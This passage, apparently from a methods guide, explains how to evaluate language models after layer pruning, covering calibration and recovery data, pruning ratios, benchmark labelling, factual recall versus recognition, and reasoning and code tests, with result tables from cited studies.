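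Ding and colleagues used general text, the standard instruction dataset Alpaca, or the original training data for both calibration and recovery. They pruned at a 20% ratio and averaged the results of ShortGPT and SliceGPT. General text and Alpaca kept scores on the easier benchmarks fairly stable but left scores on the hard ones near zero. The original training data gave the best results throughout. Because the experiment changed the calibration and recovery text together, it doesn't show which one caused the losses.

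A second experiment varied them separately, and the table gives its results for a 20% ratio. The scores match those reported elsewhere in the paper for SliceGPT, so they are for width pruning. IFEval tests whether a response follows explicit instructions, and HumanEval+ consists of short programming tasks.

| Calibration text | Recovery text | Average of seven classification tests | IFEval | HumanEval+ |
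|---|---|---|---|---|
| (intact model) | (none) | 74.2 | 74.1 | 77.5 |
| Web text | Alpaca | 67.2 | 27.9 | 3.6 |
| Web text | Original training data | 66.3 | 51.2 | 19.9 |
| Original training data | Alpaca | 67.9 | 49.5 | 69.7 |
| Original training data | Original training data | 66.6 | 65.1 | 69.6 |

The choice of calibration text determined whether the model kept almost all or almost none of its coding ability, but it made little difference to classification. An evaluator who looked only at the classification scores would miss this effect.

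The calibration text did not affect which whole layers Block Influence selected for removal. The ranking shifted slightly between five texts, but the six least important layers were always 23 to 28. Any effect of the data must then come from recovery training. With the same layers removed, the average over the seven classification tests varied only from 63.6% to 66.4% across five recovery texts, but individual tests varied more. After training on the original data, BoolQ was at 68.3%, against about 79% for the other four texts, while HellaSwag was 5 to 9 points higher than with those texts.

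*Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) describes the same pattern in methods that delete individual weights. It calls the apparent robustness to calibration data "an averaging artifact" because gains on some abilities cancel losses on others, and the usual averages leave some abilities out. Yun and colleagues report that using Wikipedia text instead of web text in their repair method changed the average by at most 1.09 points, but they tested only common-sense questions, where such stability is least informative.

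Criteria that score layers by accuracy are much more sensitive to the choice of calibration data than cosine similarity is. Hinostroza and colleagues delete whichever layer's removal lowers accuracy least on the calibration set. After they removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3-8B, average accuracy on eight tests was 65.0% when they calibrated on a mixture of training questions from all eight, 63.2% with questions from ARC-Easy alone and 50.2% with web text. Choosing layers by cosine similarity gave about 60% with every calibration set. Although the ARC-Easy average was only 1.8 points below the mixture's, accuracy on MMLU was 44.8% with ARC-Easy and 58.0% with the mixture. An accuracy-based criterion preserves the abilities its calibration questions test, so an evaluation needs some tests that weren't used to choose the layers.

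### Pruning ratios

Testing several pruning ratios shows whether a score holds steady and then collapses or falls from the first deletion, which a single ratio cannot show. A sensible series is to remove one layer, two layers, and then about 10%, 20% and 40% of the layers, which in a 32-layer model means 1, 2, 3, 6 and 13 layers.

Removing one or two layers shows whether an ability can tolerate any loss of layers. It can also reveal early that a criterion for choosing layers is bad. When Jo and colleagues deleted two layers from Llama-3-8B, the average loss ranged from 1.9 to 8.7 points across four criteria that remove whole layers. Removing 10% and 20% of the layers covers the range most people would consider using. At 40%, scores tend to diverge on tests that held up equally well at 20%. There is little reason to go much further, because scores can fall close to chance. At 60%, ShortGPT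 averaged 41.5% on the seven classification tests in Ding and colleagues, where guessing would score about 36%.

The share of layers removed differs slightly from the share of parameters removed, because removing layers leaves the embedding and output weights in place. A comparison with width pruning should match the share of parameters removed, and a comparison between criteria for choosing layers should match the number of layers removed.

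### Before and after recovery training

A fair comparison needs scores from before recovery training, which show the effect of the deletion itself, as well as scores from afterwards, which show how well the model someone would actually use performs. Ding and colleagues report only the later scores in their main results, so readers can't tell from those results whether a deletion was harmless or did damage that training repaired.

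Recovery training can also erase the difference between criteria for choosing which layers to remove. Hinostroza and colleagues rescaled scores so that 0 means guessing and 100 means every answer correct, then fine-tuned models that had lost a quarter of their layers. Models pruned by accuracy reached 60.5, those pruned by cosine similarity reached 59.6, and those that had lost random layers came close. With half the layers gone, the scores were 42.2 for accuracy, 31.2 for cosine similarity and 20.5 for random layers. An experiment that removes 25% of layers and tests only after recovery training is therefore weak evidence of whether the criterion chose well. The researchers acknowledge that their results are slightly optimistic, because they reported the best test score from up to ten rounds of training. Using a separate validation set to choose the round avoids this bias.

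The intact model should receive the same recovery training as the pruned one, because fine-tuning changes scores even when no layer is missing. Garcia found this on Qwen3-8B, where training on text resembling the test text lowered perplexity by itself. After accounting for that effect, recovery training reversed 48% to 60% of the perplexity increase caused by pruning. The full design scores both the intact and pruned models with and without the extra training.

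### Choosing tests by what they demand

Published papers label some tests as measuring different capabilities, so two papers can report identical scores but reach different conclusions. HellaSwag is not the only test with conflicting labels.

| Test | Labels in the literature | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Reasoning; knowledge; classification | Rank four given endings of a passage |
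| MMLU | World knowledge in Hinostroza and colleagues; reasoning in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* | Rank four given answers to an exam question |
| LAMBADA | Reasoning in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*; language modelling in *Pruning Laws* | Predict a passage's last word from its wider context |
| CoQA | Question answering in *Pruning Laws* | Find an answer in a passage and write it |
| TruthfulQA, as Ding and colleagues score it | Generation | Assign more probability to true answers than to false ones |

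When ShortGPT removed 60% of the instruction-following model, the programming scores fell to almost zero, but the TruthfulQA score was 47.1%, compared with 46.8% for the intact model. Counting TruthfulQA as a generation task therefore raises the "generation" average from 4.2% to 12.8%.

The most misleading labels come with the most precise formula. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, fitted a curve to the scores of ten models at ratios from 10% to 90%:

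score after pruning = original score × P₀ × (1 − r)^α

Here r is the pruning ratio, α sets how fast the score falls, and P₀ corrects for the starting level. For "reasoning" they found α = 0.22 and P₀ = 0.95, so a model that has lost half its parameters keeps about 82% of its score. For "question answering" they found α = 2.42 and P₀ = 1.45, so the model keeps about 27%. They conclude that reasoning is the most robust family and suggest pruning 60% to 70% of a model meant for reasoning-heavy work.

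Sengupta and colleagues' reasoning family consists of PIQA, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. In all five, the model chooses among given answers rather than writing a calculation, proof or program. Raw accuracy also overstates how much ability a pruned model keeps, because guessing scores 50% on PIQA and WinoGrande. Llama-3-8B gets 73.6% on WinoGrande, so a pruned model that only guessed would still keep 68% of its score. The question-answering family in the main study contains only CoQA, where the model reads a passage and writes the answer. They attribute the collapse in CoQA scores partly to lost retrieval of knowledge, although the answers are in the prompt.

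Sengupta and colleagues' own follow-up supports a different reading. They removed layers from GPT-OSS-20B by Block Influence and added CommonsenseQA, a question-answering test with given options. Scores on CommonsenseQA declined gradually (α = 0.52), much like those on the "reasoning" tests, while scores on CoQA, which is in the same family but requires written answers, collapsed (α = 3.53). They therefore recommend reporting coefficients for each test when a family is mixed. The curve also fits layer removal poorly: for the layer-merging method in the main study, it explains about 20% of the variation and misses the stable stretch below a 10% ratio.

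The criterion for choosing which layers to delete can also change which family a test appears to belong to. Gromov and colleagues reported that HellaSwag accuracy declined early. But when Hinostroza and colleagues chose which layers to delete from Llama-3-8B by accuracy on HellaSwag's training questions, the model still scored above 75% with 22% of its layers gone. GSM8K accuracy barely declined after two deletions. Part of the early decline therefore came from the choice of layers.

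Two tests make a much better comparison if they differ only in where the answer comes from, or only in whether the model ranks answers or writes one, than if they just have different labels.

### What to fix and record

Keep these the same throughout the comparison:

- the original checkpoint, the evaluation software and its version, the prompts, the number of worked examples in each prompt, and the grading rule;
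- the number of layers removed, whenever criteria compete;
- the recovery data and number of training steps, for pruned and intact models alike;
- the set of tests, which every model in the comparison takes in full.

Record these for every result:

- the selection criterion, whether it scored all layers once or again after each deletion, and the code that computed it;
- the exact layers removed, and whether numbering starts at 0 or 1;
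- the calibration text, the number and length of its samples, and any overlap with the tests;
- the pruning ratio, both in layers and as a share of parameters;
- the recovery method, data, steps and stopping rule, with scores from before and after;
- each test's own score, chance level, source of the answer and grading method, alongside any average;
- the scores of the random-removal control, with the number of seeds.

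## Testing factual knowledge

Removing layers usually damages a model's ability to recall an answer unaided far more than its ability to recognize it among multiple-choice options. A factual evaluation therefore has to measure both, preferably on the same facts.

### One exam, three ways of grading

Song and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and, after each removal, scored the model on MMLU in three ways. They compared the likelihoods of the answer options, scored the probability of the answer as a continuation of the text, and let the model write until it reached a final answer.

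With either kind of likelihood scoring, most of the damage came from removing the earliest layers. When the models had to write their answers, removing a middle or deep layer also caused substantial drops in performance. The flat MMLU curve that Gromov and colleagues found is therefore not evidence of how well pruned models would write answers to the same questions.

Song and colleagues attribute the extra damage to a loss of multi-step reasoning and long-range consistency. But a damaged model can also lose points without losing a fact, by rambling past the answer or never naming an option. The description of the protocol doesn't specify whether the options stay in the prompt during generation. If they do, the model still doesn't have to recall the answer. The experiment shows that the grading method can reverse a conclusion about which layers matter, but it doesn't isolate recall.

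### Facts that a model recognises but cannot produce

The gap between recognition and recall exists even in unpruned models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 such models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions per fact. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article text before the fact and asked it to complete the statement or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the article, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, they asked where Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

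GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Models did worse on the reversed questions when they had to write the answer, but not when they chose from options. A model can therefore answer a multiple-choice question correctly but fail to give the same fact when asked directly.

Pruning can widen this gap. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B the same 200 questions in each of nine languages, both as open questions and as multiple choice, before and after pruning. They deleted half of the model's individual weights rather than whole layers, and they put the passage containing the answer in the prompt, so their results don't measure the effects of layer removal or recall from memory. The same paired design can be used to test both.

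This comparison used only questions that the intact model had answered correctly in both formats. The pruned model still picked the right option but no longer wrote the right answer for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. In these cases the correct first token had usually slipped only a few places, to a median rank of 3.5. When the models took the most probable token at every step, accuracy fell from 46.9% before pruning to 37.8% after. When each model drew ten random samples per question, at least one was correct for 57.0% of questions before pruning and 56.3% after. This suggests that pruning had mostly made the correct answers less likely rather than erased them, although a model that is right only once in ten tries is not usable. In smaller Qwen models, pruning harmed recognition at least as much as generation.

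One of their examples also shows how grading can exaggerate the loss. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century", which they count as wrong. The pruned model's answer is vaguer but not false, since 1427 is in the 15th century. Their grader checks whether an answer contains the reference text, so it cannot distinguish vaguer answers from false ones.

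Multiple-choice tests can also understate differences between pruned models that have been retrained. In *ShortOPD* (2026), one retraining method beat another by 0.87 to 2.08 points on four multiple-choice tests and by 6.44 to 9.01 points on free-form generation. Those models had undergone width pruning or a hybrid form of pruning.

### A test that broken models pass

Ding and colleagues ran two factual tests on their instruction-following model. PopQA consists of about 14,000 short questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. Ding and colleagues scored it without any writing, by the share of probability that the model gives to the true answers on a fixed list:

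score = Σ p(true answers) / ( Σ p(true answers) + Σ p(false answers) )

The table gives the results for the four criteria that delete whole layers, all after recovery training.

| Criterion | PopQA, 20% removed | PopQA, 60% removed | TruthfulQA, 20% removed | TruthfulQA, 60% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (intact model) | 29.4 | 29.4 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| Block Influence (ShortGPT) | 13.2 | 5.7 | 45.2 | 47.1 |
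| Change in perplexity | 21.6 | 5.4 | 36.0 | 42.0 |
| Gradient-based estimate | 15.3 | 6.5 | 45.5 | 43.7 |
| SLEB | 15.7 | 7.4 | 41.7 | 44.5 |

The effect of removing single layers may not predict the effect of removing several together. When Nepal and colleagues removed layers one at a time, no layer stood out as critical for trivia questions. But when Ding and colleagues removed six layers at once, 20% of the total, their model lost between 27% and 55% of its PopQA score.

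After ShortGPT removed 60% of its layers, the model matched the intact one on TruthfulQA, although it solved none of the programming tasks in HumanEval and answered fewer than 6% of the PopQA questions correctly.

The best criterion also depends on the test. At 20%, choosing layers by perplexity preserved the most recall but gave the lowest TruthfulQA score. Choosing the criterion with the highest TruthfulQA score would have meant a PopQA score about 6 points lower.

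The scoring formula may explain why a badly damaged model scores so well. A model that gave every listed answer the same probability would score the share of listed answers that are true, which is 44% for a question with four true and five false answers. A model whose probabilities no longer depend on the truth should drift towards a value of this kind, and the intact model's 46.8 may be barely above it. This would explain why all four criteria ended up between 42 and 47 once most of the layers were gone. It would also mean that a score well below that range, such as the 36.0 for the perplexity criterion, can come from a model that still retains the misconceptions. Both explanations are conjectures, since Ding and colleagues did not examine the probabilities behind the scores.

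A score is evidence of knowledge only if a model without that knowledge would be unlikely to reach it. A working model and a badly damaged one are about equally likely to score 47, so that result doesn't help distinguish them.

The same insensitivity appears in two small hybrid models, which combine attention with a mechanism that carries information along the text using less computation. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) switched off one mechanism at a time, without retraining. Every layer of Falcon-H1-0.5B has both mechanisms side by side, so the rest of the layer keeps running when one is switched off. Each layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B has only one of the two, so switching off a mechanism skips whole layers of that type.

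| Model and part switched off | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1-0.5B, intact | 56.8 | 40.0 | 22.3 |
| Attention off | 22.8 | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| Cheaper mechanism off | 22.4 | 3.0 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, intact | 48.9 | 35.0 | 28.5 |
| Attention layers off | 21.4 | 0.0 | 26.7 |
| Layers with the cheaper mechanism off | 25.0 | 0.0 | 23.0 |

Both models fell to about chance on MMLU, while their TruthfulQA scores changed by at most 5.5 points and rose in Falcon. Borobia and colleagues also switched off each mechanism in only the early, middle or late third of Falcon's layers. All six versions scored slightly above the intact model on TruthfulQA, including two that lost more than half of their MMLU score. Borobia and colleagues suggest that damage may reduce a model's confidence in misleading answers. A simpler explanation is that the intact models scored roughly what guessing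 would on a question with four or five options, so their scores had almost no room to fall.

Before relying on a factual test, evaluators should run it on a deliberately broken model, such as the same model with 60% of its layers deleted. If the broken model scores close to the intact one, a good score on the test does not show that a pruned model has kept its knowledge.

### Rare and common facts

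PopQA records how many views the Wikipedia page of each question's subject receives, so evaluators can compare famous subjects with obscure ones. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-it in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*. They split the questions into equal thirds by popularity and removed 5% to 25% of the layers without recovery training. They chose which layers to remove either by Block Influence or by a score that combines each layer's effect on the hidden state, the size of its weights and its position in the stack.

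On PopQA, Wu and colleagues found that common facts usually lost a larger share of their original accuracy than rare ones, though they remained the most accurate group in most settings where the model still worked. After ShortGPT removed 5% of Llama's layers, the model got wrong 19% of the questions about rare subjects that it had previously answered correctly, compared with 38% to 40% for common and moderately common subjects.

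A report should give both the points lost and the share lost for each group, because the groups start at different levels of accuracy. Llama answered 26% of all PopQA questions correctly, and it scored about 30 points higher on the common third than on the other two thirds, which puts common facts near 46% and rare ones near 16%. Applying the loss rates to these levels, and ignoring answers that changed from wrong to right, gives about 28% for common facts and 13% for rare ones. The pruned model would still be about twice as accurate on common facts, even though it had lost far more there.

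Under ShortGPT, the gap in retention between rare and common facts peaked when 10% to 15% of the layers had been removed, at 42 points for Llama, 45 for Qwen and 53 for Gemma. It narrowed at 25% because every group had lost most of its accuracy by then.

The pattern was also weaker on a second benchmark, Head-to-Tail, which has about 18,000 questions on films, books, academic work and general topics. Across pruning and other forms of compression, models kept a larger share of rare facts than of common ones in 104 of 105 combinations of model and setting on PopQA, but in only 82 of 105 on Head-to-Tail.

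Guessing may partly explain why rare facts seem robust to layer removal. PopQA includes questions about things like a person's occupation or a film's genre, which a model can sometimes infer from the name alone. If many correct answers about obscure subjects are inferred this way, they could survive damage that destroys specific memories. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation. Calderon and colleagues excluded guessable facts from their benchmark and tested intact models. In the strongest models, rare facts were stored almost as often as popular ones, but recall was often more than 25 points lower for the rare facts.

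The loss of factual knowledge depends as much on the model as on popularity. With the combined score, removing up to 20% of the layers made Qwen lose between 21% and 24% of its previously correct PopQA answers, while Llama lost between 43% and 79%. Ding and colleagues retrained their pruned models but did not split PopQA by popularity, so neither study measures how recovery training affects rare facts.

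### Building the tests

Open questions without supporting text (closed-book questions) should form the core of a factual evaluation, with separate results for rare and common subjects. PopQA suits this because a model that has lost the facts scores close to zero. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) found that closed-book accuracy is also sensitive to the deletion of individual weights. The rare group needs the most questions. If the intact model answers 16% of them correctly, a sample of 500 has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which could hide a small loss. Using a third of PopQA, about 4,700 questions, reduces the standard error to about 0.5 points.

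**Testing the same facts as multiple choice** shows how much of the loss is in recall. The wrong options should be of the same kind as the right one, so a question whose answer is a city should offer four cities. Calderon and colleagues also shuffled the options so that each position held the right answer equally often, which keeps a damaged model from raising its score by favouring one letter. Harder options lowered the scores of Wen and colleagues' models but barely changed the loss. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8% with ordinary wrong options, and from 85.0% to 82.1% with options that closely resembled the right answer.

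The evaluator can then take the facts that the intact model got right in both formats and group them by how the pruned model answers. The numbers here are invented and assume 1,000 such facts.

| | Picks the right option | Picks a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the right answer | 500 | 30 |
| Writes a wrong answer | 320 | 150 |

The 320 facts in the lower left cell include some lucky guesses. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so for every three facts that it fails in both formats, it picks one correctly by chance. If R is the number of facts it recognises without producing, and L the number it fails in both formats, then the number it really recognises is about

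R − L/3

This gives 320 − 50 = 270 in the example. (The section on comparable losses applies the same kind of correction to whole scores.) Comparing individual answers also needs a baseline, because some answers change under any disturbance. Asking the intact model each question in two wordings shows how many of its answers were already unstable.

**A check of the wrong answers** shows what kind of failure the accuracy score is counting. Calderon and colleagues had a language model sort answers into correct, incorrect, partly correct (right but more or less specific than the reference) and other, which includes questions that the model did not attempt. For a pruned model, it helps to distinguish further, and to label a sample of 100 to 200 wrong answers from both the intact and the pruned model:

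- *Another fact.* The model names the wrong city in a proper sentence. This is a loss of recall, and the multiple-choice result shows whether recognition survives.
- *A vaguer answer.* "The 15th century" for 1427 belongs here. These cases call for a better grader or for partial credit.
- *A refusal.* A model that declines more often may have lost the fact, or recovery training may have made it more cautious.
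- *Broken text.* Loops, strings of digits and answers that never end are evidence of damaged writing and say little about knowledge.

A few very easy questions help identify broken text. He et al. included prompts as simple as explaining to a ten-year-old why the Earth has day and night, and compressed models could still fail badly on such prompts. A model that cannot answer such a question has a problem with writing, whatever facts it retains. The evaluator should also cap answer length, because a grader that looks for the reference text anywhere in the output will credit a long, rambling answer that happens to contain it.

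The model's confidence cannot replace reading the errors. Wu and colleagues computed confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in each answer, then rescaled it to match how often such answers were right. After the 5% cut to Llama, the median confidence in answers that had just become wrong was between 0.46 and 0.51, depending on popularity. The intact model answers 26% of PopQA questions correctly, so these new errors look more trustworthy than its average answer.

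Calibration error, the usual measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, has the same flaw as TruthfulQA. Calibration error improved in 100 of the 105 combinations on PopQA, and some of the largest improvements were in models whose accuracy and confidence had both dropped sharply towards zero.

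## Testing reasoning

A model can recall a fact in a few tokens but may need thousands to solve a problem. Pruning can ruin long solutions while leaving short ones intact, so an evaluator needs tests whose solutions range from a single digit to several pages of working.

| Test | What the model writes | What a loss exposes |
|---|---|---|
| First-token arithmetic | One digit | Damage to calculation itself |
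| GSM8K | A few lines of working | Errors in setting up a problem or linking its steps |
| HumanEval+ and MBPP+ (code with unit tests) | A short program | Broken syntax, because one wrong character can fail the whole program |
| MATH500 | A longer derivation | Trouble with harder problems that need many steps |
| AIME and GPQA Diamond | Often thousands of tokens | Trouble keeping a long solution on course and correcting it |

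MATH500 has 500 competition mathematics problems, AIME 2024 has 30, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options. On all three tests, the model writes out its reasoning, but the evaluator grades only the final answer.

### Arithmetic and brackets in one token

Shrestha and colleagues designed a test in which each prompt contains a small sum, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and ends with "Answer:". The correct answer is always a single digit, so the model can't make mistakes while writing out a longer response. On 200 such problems, they recorded whether the correct digit had the highest probability and how far its log-probability had moved from its value in the intact model. The log-probability reveals damage sooner, because the correct digit can become much less likely and still be the most likely answer.

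Removing a single layer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered both measures substantially when the layer was near the middle of the stack. Removing layers at corresponding positions also hurt performance on GSM8K. Removing a quarter of the layers from models in three families lowered average accuracy from 72.5% to 29%, compared with 10% for guessing among ten digits.

They also let Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct write its answers to the same problems freely, then read the result from the text.

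| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Correct first token | Correct written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96% | 80% |
| Seven of 28 layers removed | 37% | 22% |

Most of the pruned model's loss was already present at the first token, where its accuracy was 39% of the intact model's. If long output were the only cause of the damage, the pruned model would still get the first token right about 96% of the time, because it has not yet written anything that could mislead it. Writing made the loss worse: accuracy on written answers was 28% of the intact model's, or 0.71 times the 39% kept at the first token.

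The sums are harder than the steps of an ordinary written solution in one respect, because the model has to do two operations at once instead of writing down 12 before subtracting 6. Including a set of sums with one operation, such as 9 − 4, would show whether the pruned model fails at calculation or only at doing two calculations in one pass. The intact model also needs a high score for the test to be useful. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at only 60%, so its score had less room to fall than Qwen's.

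The same method works for code. Shrestha and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol generate 200 Python expressions, each missing its final round, square or curly closing bracket. For example, `sum([2, 4]` needs a round bracket. The intact Qwen model supplied the right bracket 85% of the time, and the version with seven layers removed did so 40% of the time. A model that always supplied a closing bracket but picked among the three types at random would score about 33%, so the pruned model had lost most of its ability to tell which type of bracket was open.

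### School mathematics

GSM8K is the first test on the ladder that requires planning, and heavy pruning can push scores on it close to zero. After Shrestha and colleagues removed eight layers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its score fell from 79.3% to 0.9% before any recovery training. Qwen fell from 89.4% to 2.1% without seven of its layers, even though the researchers had chosen those layers one at a time to hurt performance on GSM8K's training problems as little as possible. A score of 2% is too low to show what broke. The one-token test is still informative because the pruned Qwen model scored 37% on it, well below the intact model's score but well above chance.

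If the pruned model still produces readable solutions, the wrong ones are worth sorting by cause. Shrestha and colleagues give an example in which a pruned model had to work out how many eggs Gary collects in a week if he buys 4 chickens, has 8 times as many after two years, and gets 6 eggs a day from each. The model correctly calculated 4 × 8 = 32 chickens, but then wrote 32 × 6 = 364 instead of 192 and finished with 364 × 7 = 2448.

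Three checks classify this answer:

1. *Compare the set-up with the problem.* The right expression is 4 × 8 × 6 × 7, and the model used exactly those numbers in that order, so its logic was sound.
2. *Recalculate every step from the model's own inputs.* The second step is wrong. So is the third, because 364 × 7 is 2,548. An evaluator who only compared the results with the reference solution would have blamed the third error on the second, and Shrestha and colleagues mark only the second.
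3. *Look for the correct answer elsewhere in the text.* The correct total, 1,344, never appears, so the grading software did not overlook it.

Pure calculation errors may matter little if the model will have a calculator when people use it, but a calculator can't fix a solution that multiplies the wrong numbers.

The third check matters more than it may seem to. Shrestha and colleagues sorted 100 wrong GSM8K answers from each model. Extraction failures or wrong formatting accounted for 18 of the intact Qwen model's errors and 6 of the pruned and retrained model's. Because the pruned model fails far more problems, these errors lowered its accuracy by about 4 points, compared with about 2 for the intact model. These losses are small here, but they could determine which of two lightly pruned models scores higher.

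### Code that has to run

Code is easier to diagnose than mathematics because running a program shows how it failed. In one example from Shrestha and colleagues, the task was to find the fewest changes needed to make a list read the same forwards and backwards. The pruned model's program took the correct approach, comparing each element with its mirror image and counting the mismatches. But it had a one-character error, `arr[n - 1 - i)` instead of `arr[n - 1 - i]`, which was all that kept it from passing. Python could not run the program, so it failed every unit test.

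Shrestha and colleagues sorted failures in generated code into unbalanced brackets, undefined variables and other invalid syntax. When they removed layer 23 from Qwen, bracket errors rose sharply. The same layer is critical for Qwen's mathematics, so one layer can serve two skills that look unrelated. In Mistral-7B, removing certain layers made the model label code blocks incorrectly, which can stop the evaluation software from finding the program.

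An evaluator can apply these categories in a fixed order, checking whether the software found any code, then whether the code parses, then whether it runs without an undefined variable, and then whether it gives the right outputs. Code that parses and runs but returns wrong outputs contains a logic error. Reporting the share of programs that parse next to the share that pass separates damaged syntax from damaged problem-solving. Broken syntax was more common on MBPP+, which gives only a description in English, than on HumanEval+, which supplies the first line of each function.

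The criterion used to choose which layers to remove has a large effect on coding performance. After Ding and colleagues removed 20% of the layers from their instruction-following model and retrained it, its HumanEval+ score fell from 77.5% to 73.4% with the gradient-based estimate, but to 40.3% with the perplexity criterion. Block Influence and SLEB both gave 60.9%.

Shrestha and colleagues removed each layer in turn from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and tested each resulting model on GSM8K (mathematics) and HumanEval+ (code). Removing some layers, including early ones in Qwen and some deeper ones in Llama, barely changed the scores. Removing others sharply lowered scores on both tests, and the positions of these layers differed between models and between mathematics and code. This fits Song and colleagues' conclusion that a layer's measured importance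 depends on the task, the metric and the model.

The single-layer experiments also test the common explanation that pruned models fail because their text degenerates into repetition. Shrestha and colleagues measured repeated four-token sequences and the similarity between different answers. Removing layer 2 from Qwen increased repetition and ruined its scores, but near the sharpest drops on mathematics and code in Qwen and Llama, the text remained largely fluent. Without layer 24, Mistral became very repetitive but kept its scores, because it answered correctly before it started rambling. Repetition is therefore useful to record alongside accuracy but can't replace it.

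### Competition mathematics and science exams

Another problem is that models of this size often score too low on the harder tests to lose much. The table shows Ding and colleagues' results for their reasoning model, which they retrained after each deletion. LiveCodeBench consists of competitive programming problems, and JEEBench uses questions from India's engineering entrance exam.

| Criterion and share of layers removed | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | JEEBench |
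|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (intact model) | 71.8 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 42.4 | 32.3 |
| Block Influence, 20% | 52.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 23.7 | 19.4 |
| Change in perplexity, 20% | 53.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 29.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient-based estimate, 20% | 53.4 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| SLEB, 20% | 49.0 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 31.8 | 14.2 |
| Block Influence, 40% | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.2 | 4.3 |
| Change in perplexity, 40% | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 2.5 |
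| Gradient-based estimate, 40% | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 | 2.9 |
| SLEB, 40% | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 | 8.6 |

MATH500 is the most informative column, because the intact model does well on it and guessing scores almost nothing. The pruned models kept 68% to 74% of the original score with 20% of layers removed, but at most 6% with 40% removed. Their ability to solve these problems collapsed somewhere between the sixth and the thirteenth deleted layer. With 40% removed, the instruction-following model kept about three quarters of its average classification score, though on different tests.

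With 20% of its layers removed, the reasoning model's MATH500 scores under the four criteria were within 4.4 points of one another. The same criteria gave the instruction-following model HumanEval+ scores that differed by up to 33 points. Choosing a different one of these criteria would not have prevented the reasoning model's loss of capability.

The AIME and LiveCodeBench columns support much weaker conclusions. On AIME, the intact model solved 6 of 30 problems and the pruned models solved 1 or none (the section on comparable losses covers samples this small). On LiveCodeBench, the intact model solved only one problem in ten. Both results are consistent with a severe loss, but neither test could have distinguished between the four criteria.

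GPQA Diamond scores are also misleading, because guessing earns 25%. The two models that scored 23.7% had lost everything the test can measure, even though their score is more than half that of the intact model. SLEB's 29.3% at a 40% ratio could plausibly come from guessing, because the test has only 198 questions. Scores of about 15% are worse than guessing. A likely reason is that many responses ended without a chosen option, which an evaluator can check by counting them.

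Ding and colleagues conclude that at high pruning ratios it matters more to preserve a model's depth than its width. Their reasoning results support this less firmly than the averages suggest. With 40% of the parameters pruned, SliceGPT, a width-pruning method, scored 29.0% on MATH500, while the best layer-deleting method scored 4.4%. But LLM-Pruner, the other width-pruning method, scored zero. On JEEBench with 20% pruned, both width-pruning methods scored below 7%, while the layer-deleting methods scored between 14% and 19%.

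SkipGPT, which skips layers token by token instead of deleting them, is the clearest example of why short tests can't be trusted. At a 20% skipping ratio, the instruction-following model scored 83.7% on HumanEval, against 84.2% for the intact model. The reasoning model, treated the same way, scored zero on MATH500. Asked how many divisors 196 has, it repeated a sentence about the problem being at the back, without mentioning a number. The HumanEval score alone would not have revealed this failure. Ding and colleagues found that SkipGPT's training had converged badly on the reasoning model, so the failure is partly one of training.

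### Giving the model longer to think

Reasoning models score higher when they have more tokens to think with or more attempts at a problem. Pruning can destroy this gain, known as test-time scaling, even when the score at a short reasoning length looks good. An evaluator should measure accuracy at several reasoning lengths, because a single score can't show whether extra thinking still helps.

A study published in October 2025, and since revised, measured how layer pruning affects two reasoning models. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and s1.1-7B has 28 and learned to reason from 1,000 problems with long worked solutions. The researchers tested both on MATH500, GPQA Diamond and AIME 2024, with thinking budgets of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. They also sampled up to 32 answers per problem and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right, a measure called pass@k.

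They removed layers in three ways:

- **ShortGPT**, which uses Block Influence, removed layers 20, 17 and 21 of Qwen3-8B, in that order, and layers 16 and 17 of s1.1-7B.
- **Deepest layers first** removed layers 34, 33 and 32 of Qwen3-8B and layers 26 and 25 of s1.1-7B.
- **LaCo** merges layers instead of simply deleting them. It adds to a layer's weights the differences between the weights of the layers after it and its own, then drops those later layers.

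For a layer l that absorbs the next m layers, with θ standing for a layer's weights, the LaCo formula is

θ*(l) = θ(l) + Σ (θ(l+k) − θ(l)), for k = 1 to m

Longer thinking stopped helping Qwen3-8B once it had lost two or three layers, at most 8% of its depth. The smaller model, s1.1-7B, was more fragile. Removing one layer noticeably weakened its gain from longer thinking, and after two, its accuracy levelled off and sometimes fell as the thinking budget grew.

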